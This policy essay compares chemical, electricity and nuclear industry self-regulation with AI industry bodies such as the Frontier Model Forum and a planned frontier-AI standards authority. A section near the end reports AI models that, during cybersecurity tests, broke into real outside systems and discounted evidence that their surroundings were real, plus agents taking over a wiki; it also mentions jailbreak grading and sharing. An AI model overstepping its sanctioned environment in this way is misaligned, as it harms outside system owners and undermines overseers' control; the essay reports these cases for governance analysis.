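American chemical companies adopted a security code through their trade association, and electricity companies had voluntary standards that Congress later turned into law. Nuclear operators, by contrast, never agreed on an enforceable security standard.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies were already losing the public's trust, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme it made every member adopt.

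The programme had six codes, on subjects such as pollution and emergency planning. They contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

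### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested the programme using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must send to the government. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each was, so that a pound of the worst counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then calculated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

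Members were dirtier than similar companies outside the programme and improved no faster. In the simpler versions of the analysis, they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but this version relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Read cautiously, the results show no sign of a benefit and weak evidence of harm.

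Pollution from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After Responsible Care began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, it helped to reduce the industry's pollution but did little to speed up improvement among its own members.

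The study has some weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier, and the analysis explained only a small part of the variation between companies. It also didn't cover accidents, where the early record is better. Members' plants seem to have had fewer accidents than they would have had outside the programme, though estimates of the difference vary a lot.

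### Free riders and badges

A company free rides when it benefits from a shared effort and leaves others to pay for it. Suppose a chemical company spends $5 million on cleaner equipment and the whole industry's reputation improves a little. Its competitors get most of that benefit for nothing. If they belong to the same voluntary scheme, they can also display its logo while spending very little, because nobody checks.

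The badge is also most useful to the companies that least deserve it. A clean company has few angry neighbours to reassure, while a dirty one can point to its membership when campaigners or lawyers challenge it, and outsiders can't tell it from the best company in the scheme. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can eventually ruin a scheme because good companies gain little from a badge that bad companies also have.

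The members' high pollution in 1990 is weak evidence of adverse selection, since most of them would have belonged to the trade association before it had a programme to join. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than those that stayed out, though they may have joined because they had the most to learn. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to avoid being linked with dirty ones.

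They contrast the chemical companies with fishermen who agree to limit their catch. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish, so they have to deal with the real problem. The chemical companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect with advertising as well as with cleaner plants. INPO also protects a shared reputation, but it has inspectors backed by a federal regulator.

### What outside auditors changed

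The association changed Responsible Care in the early 2000s, partly because regulations had come to require most of what it covered. By 2002 only 25 percent of the programme went beyond legal requirements, down from 87 percent in 1988, according to Quality Digest. From 2005 every member had to have an independent auditor certify its management system.

Third-party certification was the obvious remedy for free riding, but two later studies found no measurable benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after certification was introduced. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable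 effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

Andrew King was more optimistic in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* He credited the association with taking the criticism seriously, and thought outside checks and a system for disciplining members had helped. But the main research he cited came out in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it can't have measured much of certification's effect.

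A likely reason for the disappointing results is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and following them up, but didn't require its emissions to be below any particular level. Outside auditors can enforce only the rules the industry has written, so a company with a heavily polluting plant could pass if its management system was in order.

### The security code

After the attacks of September 2001, the American Chemistry Council added security to the programme by adopting a Security Code in 2002, which it made compulsory for members. Companies must assess how an attacker might exploit each site, then make improvements on a strict timetable. A 2021 revision put more emphasis on cyberattacks.

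The code has always included some checking. The original 13 practices, set out in the *Implementation Guide for Responsible Care Security Code of Management Practices*, included audits and third-party verification. GAO told Congress that by 2005 about 1,100 sites were taking part in a voluntary scheme in which an outsider confirmed that they had made their planned physical improvements. This check could show whether a company had built a planned fence, but it did not assess whether the fence was in the right place.

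The revised code has ten practices. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Security Code* (2024), companies verify that their systems work "through testing, auditing, third-party review, or other means", which leaves them a lot of choice. The association says its members have spent more than $27 billion on security since 2001. That is a large sum even for a large industry, which suggests that many members took the code seriously. The figure doesn't show what the money achieved, or how much of it they would have spent anyway.

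The federal government has approved the code under the SAFETY Act, which limits liability for approved anti-terrorism products and services if an attack happens anyway. Nuclear companies hoped for the same reward but didn't get it.

Its biggest limitation was that it didn't cover most dangerous sites. In 2003 GAO found that the association's members ran about 1,000 sites, or 7 percent of those that had to file federal plans for a chemical release. That figure understates the code's reach, because members had roughly 85 percent of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, according to Security Magazine's *Post-9/11 Chemical Security*. But waterworks, paper mills and fertiliser depots also store chemicals that could kill people nearby.

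GAO's *Homeland Security* (2006) describes two smaller associations with similar requirements. Outside the associations with such requirements, nobody knew how well protected the sites were. The Department of Homeland Security had identified 3,400 sites where an attack would do the most harm, but it couldn't make them improve their security and generally couldn't enter without permission. Companies complained about the cost and said they didn't know how much security was enough.

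The association had led the opposition to one Senate bill, but EHS Today's *Government Has Failed to Assess Terrorist Threat to Chemical Plants* reported that it wanted Congress to pass a law making every chemical site assess and fix its weaknesses, with federal enforcement. The association was probably sincere, but the law would also help its members commercially, because they were already paying for security and their competitors would have to pay too.

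### The federal rules, and their end

The government introduced the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007. By 2023 they covered about 3,200 high-risk sites out of some 45,000 that handled hazardous chemicals. Each covered site had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, and federal inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. The inspectors found faults such as unmonitored alarms and missing background checks, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026.

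The law behind the rules expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 that month to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). Kelly Murray, in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, a statement for the federal agency that had run the programme, wrote that for the first time in 15 years the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security. More than three years later, GAO still described the programme as discontinued.

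High-risk sites now decide for themselves how much security they need. The agency offers free advice, but it has cut most of its on-site assessments. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year. The agency can no longer require companies to report which dangerous chemicals they hold, so it is losing track of which sites are high-risk.

Nobody can say whether the sites have become less secure, or by how much. The agency hasn't assessed the effect, and GAO found the old inspection records too unreliable to use. The lapse would otherwise have been a good chance to find out whether sites under the industry's code kept up their security better than sites with no code.

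The gaps in the voluntary system are easier to see. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member sites have outside audits. Even if all of them were high-risk, about 2,000 of the 3,200 high-risk sites would be outside the scheme, though some of those belong to other associations with their own codes.

Industry associations also can't check people against the government's terrorist watchlist, because companies can't see it. The federal programme compared the names of about 500,000 workers and visitors with the list and found 13 people who were on it. The checks cost about $500,000 a year. Everyone GAO interviewed in the industry said losing them was the biggest problem since the rules ended. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but the department disagreed, partly because it no longer had the legal framework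 the old programme relied on.

### How electricity standards became law

In November 1965 a wrongly set relay in Ontario started a blackout that affected about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Electricity companies responded in 1968 by forming a reliability council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The council wrote rules for running the grid and relied on peer pressure to get companies to follow them.

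The utilities had better reasons to cooperate than the chemical companies did, because their power lines connect and one company's mistake can black out its neighbour within minutes. Even so, by the late 1990s NERC had concluded that voluntary rules weren't enough and was asking Congress to make them enforceable.

Congress acted only after another disaster. In August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim, and a software fault silenced its control-room alarms. About 50 million people lost power. FirstEnergy, which also owned the Davis-Besse reactor with the corroded lid, had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC had no power to fine it. American and Canadian investigators recommended making the rules compulsory. Congress did so in 2005, and the first standards became enforceable in June 2007.

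Teams of mostly utility staff still draft the standards, and a proposal needs a two-thirds majority in a vote weighted so that no one type of company can dominate. NERC's board, whose members must be independent of the industry, then sends it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it can't write one itself.

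FERC approved the first compulsory cybersecurity standards in January 2008. One current rule gives companies 24 hours to cut off physical and remote access to important systems when someone leaves. A voluntary nuclear standard might have contained a very similar rule about old passes and logins, but a utility that breaks the compulsory rule can be fined.

The grid's physical security standard followed an attack in April 2013, when someone with a rifle damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard and approved it in November 2014. Owners must identify the substations whose loss could destabilise the wider grid and write a plan to protect them. An outside reviewer has to check both steps. The standard doesn't specify how high a wall should be, so owners still have to judge how much protection is enough.

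### Who writes, who checks, who punishes

| | Chemicals: Responsible Care | Electricity: NERC standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The trade association | Industry teams and an industry vote, with FERC's approval |
| Who checks | Companies themselves at first; outside auditors as well since 2005 | Regional bodies that NERC supervises, and sometimes FERC's own staff |
| Who punishes | The association, which can expel a member | NERC and the regional bodies, which can impose fines that FERC may review |
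| Who can stay out | Anyone | No company that owns or runs a significant part of the grid |

Industry writes the rules in both cases, so the difference in results has more to do with whether companies can opt out. A chemical company that finds the code too expensive can leave the association and go on making chemicals, which limits how strict the association can be. NERC doesn't have this problem, because a utility can't leave the grid to avoid its rules.

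### What the fines have achieved

The 2005 law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and adjustments for inflation had raised the limit to about $1.5 million by 2024. Actual fines are much smaller. The best-known security penalty, in January 2019, was $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards, or about $79,000 each. The largest reliability penalty was $25 million, which Florida Power & Light agreed to pay after a 2008 blackout. Since 2011 NERC has let companies correct many minor violations without paying a fine.

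Companies have also found ways to keep the rules from applying to them. The original cybersecurity standards let each company decide which of its assets were critical. In April 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 29 percent of companies owning or running power stations had identified any critical assets. NERC later set fixed criteria instead. A trade association could also have done this, but its members would have been free to leave.

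FERC's staff have audited a few companies each year since 2016 and have generally reported that most of their cybersecurity practices met the standards, with some possible violations. Penalties are harder for outsiders to follow. NERC used to publish the details of cybersecurity cases without naming the company, but people kept identifying it. In 2020 FERC and NERC decided to keep such cases entirely confidential, so they are now about as secret as INPO's grades, except that a government agency can see everything.

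A utility can also comply with the standards and still be vulnerable. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers. The physical security standard is meant to prevent the collapse of the wider grid, which this attack never threatened, and NERC decided the following spring not to extend the standard to more substations. The standards have made utilities do things that many of them were not doing voluntarily, but no one has measured how many attacks this has prevented.

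Congress also passed different kinds of law for the two industries. FERC's power over grid standards has no expiry date, so a single senator can't end it by objecting to a renewal.

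## How do AI industry forums compare?

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to WINS is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 as a non-profit for the safety and security of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists all six members, although its home page still named only the four founders in August 2026.

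The Forum works on both kinds of security that these companies need. They have to protect their models from theft and tampering, much as a nuclear operator guards its material. They also have to stop people from using the models to do harm, for example to make a biological weapon.

The Forum has little money for this. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is less than WINS has and about a thirty-seventh of INPO's budget. Its annual report doesn't give staff numbers, but there can't be many. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), which proposes copying the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year, so three would use up the Forum's 2025 revenue. Its members could easily afford to give more. Anthropic, one of those members, went public in November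 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of outside research funded by the Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists. One grant went towards a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone with practical problems in virus research.

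### What members publish and share

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five technical reports issued by the end of July 2026. A 2024 brief gives a baseline for how companies protect their models, and a June 2026 brief covers security for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Like WINS's guides, these documents are voluntary, and the Forum doesn't report checking whether its members follow them.

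Some of this work deals with a problem that nuclear operators would recognise, which is deciding who should see sensitive information. In a 2025 brief on biological risks, the Forum proposed sorting test results into three tiers, for the public, for trusted experts and for the company alone. In November 2026 it proposed a scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The scale takes account of how much a jailbreak lets someone do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A common scale could help a company decide which warnings to deal with first.

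In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share more sensitive information in private. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats to models, such as a group that is trying to steal one
- worrying capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at acting without human direction

Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all these kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for requests that could be innocent or dangerous, such as a question about a virus. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership.

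So the members exchange some useful material, but the update doesn't give the number of reports or describe a case in which one company's warning led another to fix its model. The agreement is also voluntary, whereas INPO's members have to report certain failures.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting. In slides for a US government standards agency, it described incident reports as typically going one way, from a company to an authority, after something has gone wrong. INPO also passes the lessons from a report on to every other plant. In its May brief on the subject, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections so that companies would share more.

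### Other bodies, existing and planned

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC. Many industries have such a centre, through which companies warn one another about cyberattacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the work of setting it up to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)).

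In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's existing centre for sharing threat information, expressed doubts about a new one. A company that already belongs to a centre might reasonably prefer not to join another, since many attacks on AI companies are ordinary attacks on computers.

Government agencies also do some of this work. In January 2025 CISA (2025) published a voluntary procedure for companies to share information about AI security incidents with it and with each other. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, has an AI Security Center. The center helped write guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems, as HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* reports.

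Three of the Forum's members have the most ambitious plan. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an idea it traced to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The companies tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

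Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an authority that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The standards would be voluntary, and the companies were still discussing who could join and whether the authority would test models itself (now Finance's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*).

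| Body | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Running since 2023 | Shares information; puts its views to governments |
| AI-ISAC | Under discussion in February 2026 | Would share information |
| CISA and the NSA's AI Security Center | Running, as parts of government | Share information and publish guidance |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Would set standards, certify auditors and possibly test models; penalties undecided |

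None of the bodies already operating goes beyond sharing information, the second of an industry body's five functions. The planned authority could reach the fourth, inspection, if its auditors got proper access. But a company that failed an audit might face no consequence beyond embarrassment.

### Do AI companies share a fate?

American utilities accepted INPO's criticism partly because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies are in a similar position, because an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation.

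Some evidence for this comes from 2026. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions have since ended, but they show that the government's worry about one company can quickly spread to another. The Decoder also reported that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed the same letter calling for ways to coordinate the pace of automated AI research.

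But AI companies compete much more directly than the utilities of 1979 did. A household couldn't easily change its electricity supplier after a reactor meltdown, whereas a business that loses confidence in one AI model can usually switch to another. A rival's accident could therefore bring an AI company more customers, as long as the public blamed only the rival.

Competition also puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw no sense in binding itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI shortened its safety tests under the same pressure. This is the usual free-rider problem, and it's probably worse in AI because a company can lose so much by being a few months late.

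I think a catastrophe at one AI company would hurt all of them, but the smaller failures that an industry body would deal with from day to day would hurt the others much less.

### Chief executives, inspectors and grades

The heads of the utilities sit on INPO's board. The Forum's board has one person from each member company. Most of them are in charge of policy or public affairs, and none is a chief executive. They can agree on a brief, but they probably can't delay a product. The chief executives have taken an interest in other ways. Hassabis proposed the standards body, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

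AI companies don't send engineers to inspect one another, and it is hard to see how they could, because an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn commercially valuable things. Independent inspectors are more realistic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a market of private auditors, some of them non-profits, so that the public needn't rely on companies "grading their own homework" or on governments having enough experts. The Forum has published a technical report on outside assessments, so its members accept the idea in principle. The auditors would lack one advantage of INPO's peer reviewers, who do the same job at their own plants as the people they inspect.

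No industry body grades AI companies either. The Forum's new scale would rate individual jailbreaks, not companies. But if every company used the scale, an auditor could grade them by counting how many severe jailbreaks each one had and measuring how long it took to fix them. The companies with the worst results would have a good reason to oppose publication of the figures.

### An insurer and a regulator

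American utilities own the insurer that reads INPO's evaluations, but AI companies have nothing similar. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, should ideally cover a few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Such an insurer would have the money and the motive to inspect its customers. But Trout doubts one will appear unless a law requires developers to buy this cover.

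Thomas is more sceptical about insurance. Private nuclear insurers together insure each plant for only $500 million, and the government has to provide another layer above that. Cyber insurers have recently made their customers safer, but mostly by insisting on well-known precautions such as installing software updates. That experience helps little with a new kind of model. A mutual with only six members would also spread the risk badly, because one disaster could bankrupt it.

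A regulator can close a nuclear plant that ignores INPO. The European Union has an AI Act, but American controls on frontier models have been improvised. The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 showed that the government can stop a release when it wants to. But companies had no standard to meet beforehand, so an industry body couldn't have warned a member that it was about to fall short.

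This may change. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license independent organisations to check whether companies' safety plans keep catastrophic risks acceptably low, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). Hashim and his co-authors report that in November the bill's sponsor updated it and California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power a regulator should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposes an evaluator that couldn't block a model, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Only Anthropic's plan would give an industry body the kind of backing the NRC gives INPO.

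### Antitrust, outsiders and speed

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the Forum states that its sharing arrangements keep members within that law. Warning a rival about a jailbreak seems fairly safe legally, since customers benefit. An agreement among the largest developers to delay their next models would be much riskier, even if safety were the only motive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. Antitrust law can worsen that problem by forbidding the agreement that would solve it.

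The small number of frontier AI companies would both help and hinder an industry body. Thomas expects that a body for frontier developers would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 in the stockbrokers' body, so a supervisor could watch each of them closely. But each member would be powerful, and expelling one would leave a large gap in the body's coverage. Anonymous reporting would also be difficult. If six companies belong and one anonymously reports an embarrassing failure, the other five can probably guess which company it was.

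Some important developers are outside the Forum. Thomas said in April 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer that hadn't joined, but he was evidently thinking of American companies, since no Chinese developer is a member. Several of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A developer can't recall such a model if someone later finds a dangerous flaw, and users can remove its safeguards.

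An industry body can't do much about this without a law. Thomas suggests barring American cloud companies from hosting foreign models that haven't passed the body's tests, and keeping a public register of approved open-weight models. He accepts that a determined individual would evade these rules, but expects them to cover most business use.

Like AI companies, the reactor start-ups that hesitate to join INPO compete and have designs to protect, but a reactor stays much the same for decades. An AI company may replace its main model several times between two INPO-style evaluations, so a visit every two years would mostly produce findings about models no longer in use. Inspectors would do better to examine things that last longer, such as who can approve a release, how the company controls access to its models, and whether staff can report a problem without harming their careers. Howsley wanted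 to ask nuclear companies' boards much the same questions.

### Models that broke out of their tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

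Meta confirmed a similar case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its model had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The Forum's agreement would have allowed the companies to warn one another, since the worrying capabilities it covers include a model's skill at breaking into computers. The agreement less clearly covers the faulty test set-up, which was neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. It isn't publicly known whether any warning went through the Forum.

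A body like WINS would have helped people talk about the problem. It might have invited the staff who run such tests to a workshop to discuss an imaginary case in which a test model reaches a computer that nobody recognises. Each participant could have explained what their company would do next without admitting that a similar incident had already happened there. WINS might also have written a guide with questions for managers, such as who confirms that a test is cut off from the internet and who can stop it outside working hours. A company could have paid for a confidential review of its test set-up. But WINS couldn't have required anyone to report an incident, read the guide or fix anything.

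A body like INPO would have put more pressure on the companies:

1. The first company reports the incident to the body within days.
2. The body warns every other member and makes a recommendation, for example that somebody outside the test team must check the connections before each test.
3. Members have to act on the recommendation, and inspectors later ask to see the records of those checks.
4. If a company hasn't made the changes, its grade suffers and the head of the body calls its chief executive, then its board.

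It is uncertain whether this would have prevented any of the later incidents. The public dates are mostly disclosure dates, so some of the intrusions may have happened before anyone could have sent a warning. An inspection beforehand might have been more useful, because an outsider who asked for proof that the test was isolated could have found the open connection. But INPO's evaluators have also missed serious problems.

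An INPO for AI might also have told the public less. Anthropic published its own assessment, while INPO would have circulated the report to members in confidence. But companies don't always disclose incidents promptly. In another 2026 case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, and the company seems to have known many months before the public did, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026). A duty to report would have informed OpenAI's competitors, and a sensible scheme would also require the company to tell the affected system's owner.

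Moody also describes an incident during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, so warnings sent only to AI companies would miss some of the people who most need them.

### The cryptography statement

The rival AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secure, and told the US government. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), announced on 5 December 2026, said both companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

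The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement didn't announce a pause.

The case shows that direct competitors can coordinate on sensitive findings and don't necessarily need a forum to do it. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Both companies depend on encryption themselves, and keeping an attack secret is a much smaller sacrifice for them than holding back a new model would be. A powerful government agency was also pressing them.

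The arrangement covers only two companies, and nobody outside them and the government can check how well they are keeping the secret. Another developer's model could also find the same weaknesses. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

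A flaw in encryption software also poses the same trade-off as a faulty alarm at a nuclear plant. The software's maintainers need the details to repair it, but each extra person who knows them could leak them. A standing body could decide in advance who gets such details and when, so that two companies wouldn't have to improvise.

### An INPO for AI, or a FINRA?

Researchers have often looked to nuclear power for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this work, found that researchers writing about domestic safety regulation were quite optimistic about adapting the nuclear industry's practices. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager drew four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation. They concluded that voluntary bodies such as the Forum can play an important part in making AI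 safer by using the companies' expertise, and they made recommendations for governments and the industry.

By 2026 the discussion had moved to a stronger model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Every American stockbroking firm must belong to FINRA, which writes rules, inspects its members and can ban them from the business, under the supervision of a federal agency. This makes it more like the electricity industry's NERC than INPO. Google and Hassabis both proposed a version for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another, which would report to the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

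Thomas's proposals are the most detailed. In April he suggested turning the Forum into such a body, because it already brings most of the companies together and lacks only compulsory membership, legal authority and a government supervisor. For example, if a company's new model scored above a set level on a test of whether it could help make biological weapons, the company would have to run further tests, and reduce the danger if the results were bad, before releasing it. If the company released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company.

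In July he worked out who would run the body. Its board would have two or three more independent members than industry members, unlike INPO's. The body's own staff would inspect companies, while staff on loan from member companies would only help to draft rules. Safety officers at each company might need a licence from the body before they could sign off a test, which would make the licence far more valuable than a WINS certificate is today. A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay for all this, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw its funding.

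The supervisor could order the body to write a rule by a deadline, and could write the rule itself if the result was inadequate. This goes further than FERC's power over NERC.

RAND, an American research organisation, describes several other arrangements for AI security, including an industry consortium that certifies companies and a government-enforced standard for developers of high-risk models.

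Some critics think the industry would be too easy on itself. Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports, and the Fortune article argued that AI companies should not judge their own safety, just as public companies should not approve their own accounts. These objections apply most strongly to the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning, because it copies FINRA but would have no federal supervisor. They apply less to Thomas's version, which would be supervised, though it would still depend heavily on information from the companies.

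Others worry that the rules would be too hard on start-ups and open-source developers. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* points out that they don't have the lawyers and security teams that the largest developers already have to deal with certification. Thomas replies that building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of complying wouldn't keep anyone out. That is convincing as long as the rules apply only to frontier models. He would start with models that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a level only a handful on the market have reached, and let the government supervisor change the threshold later. If the members could set it themselves, they could lower it to cover their smaller competitors.
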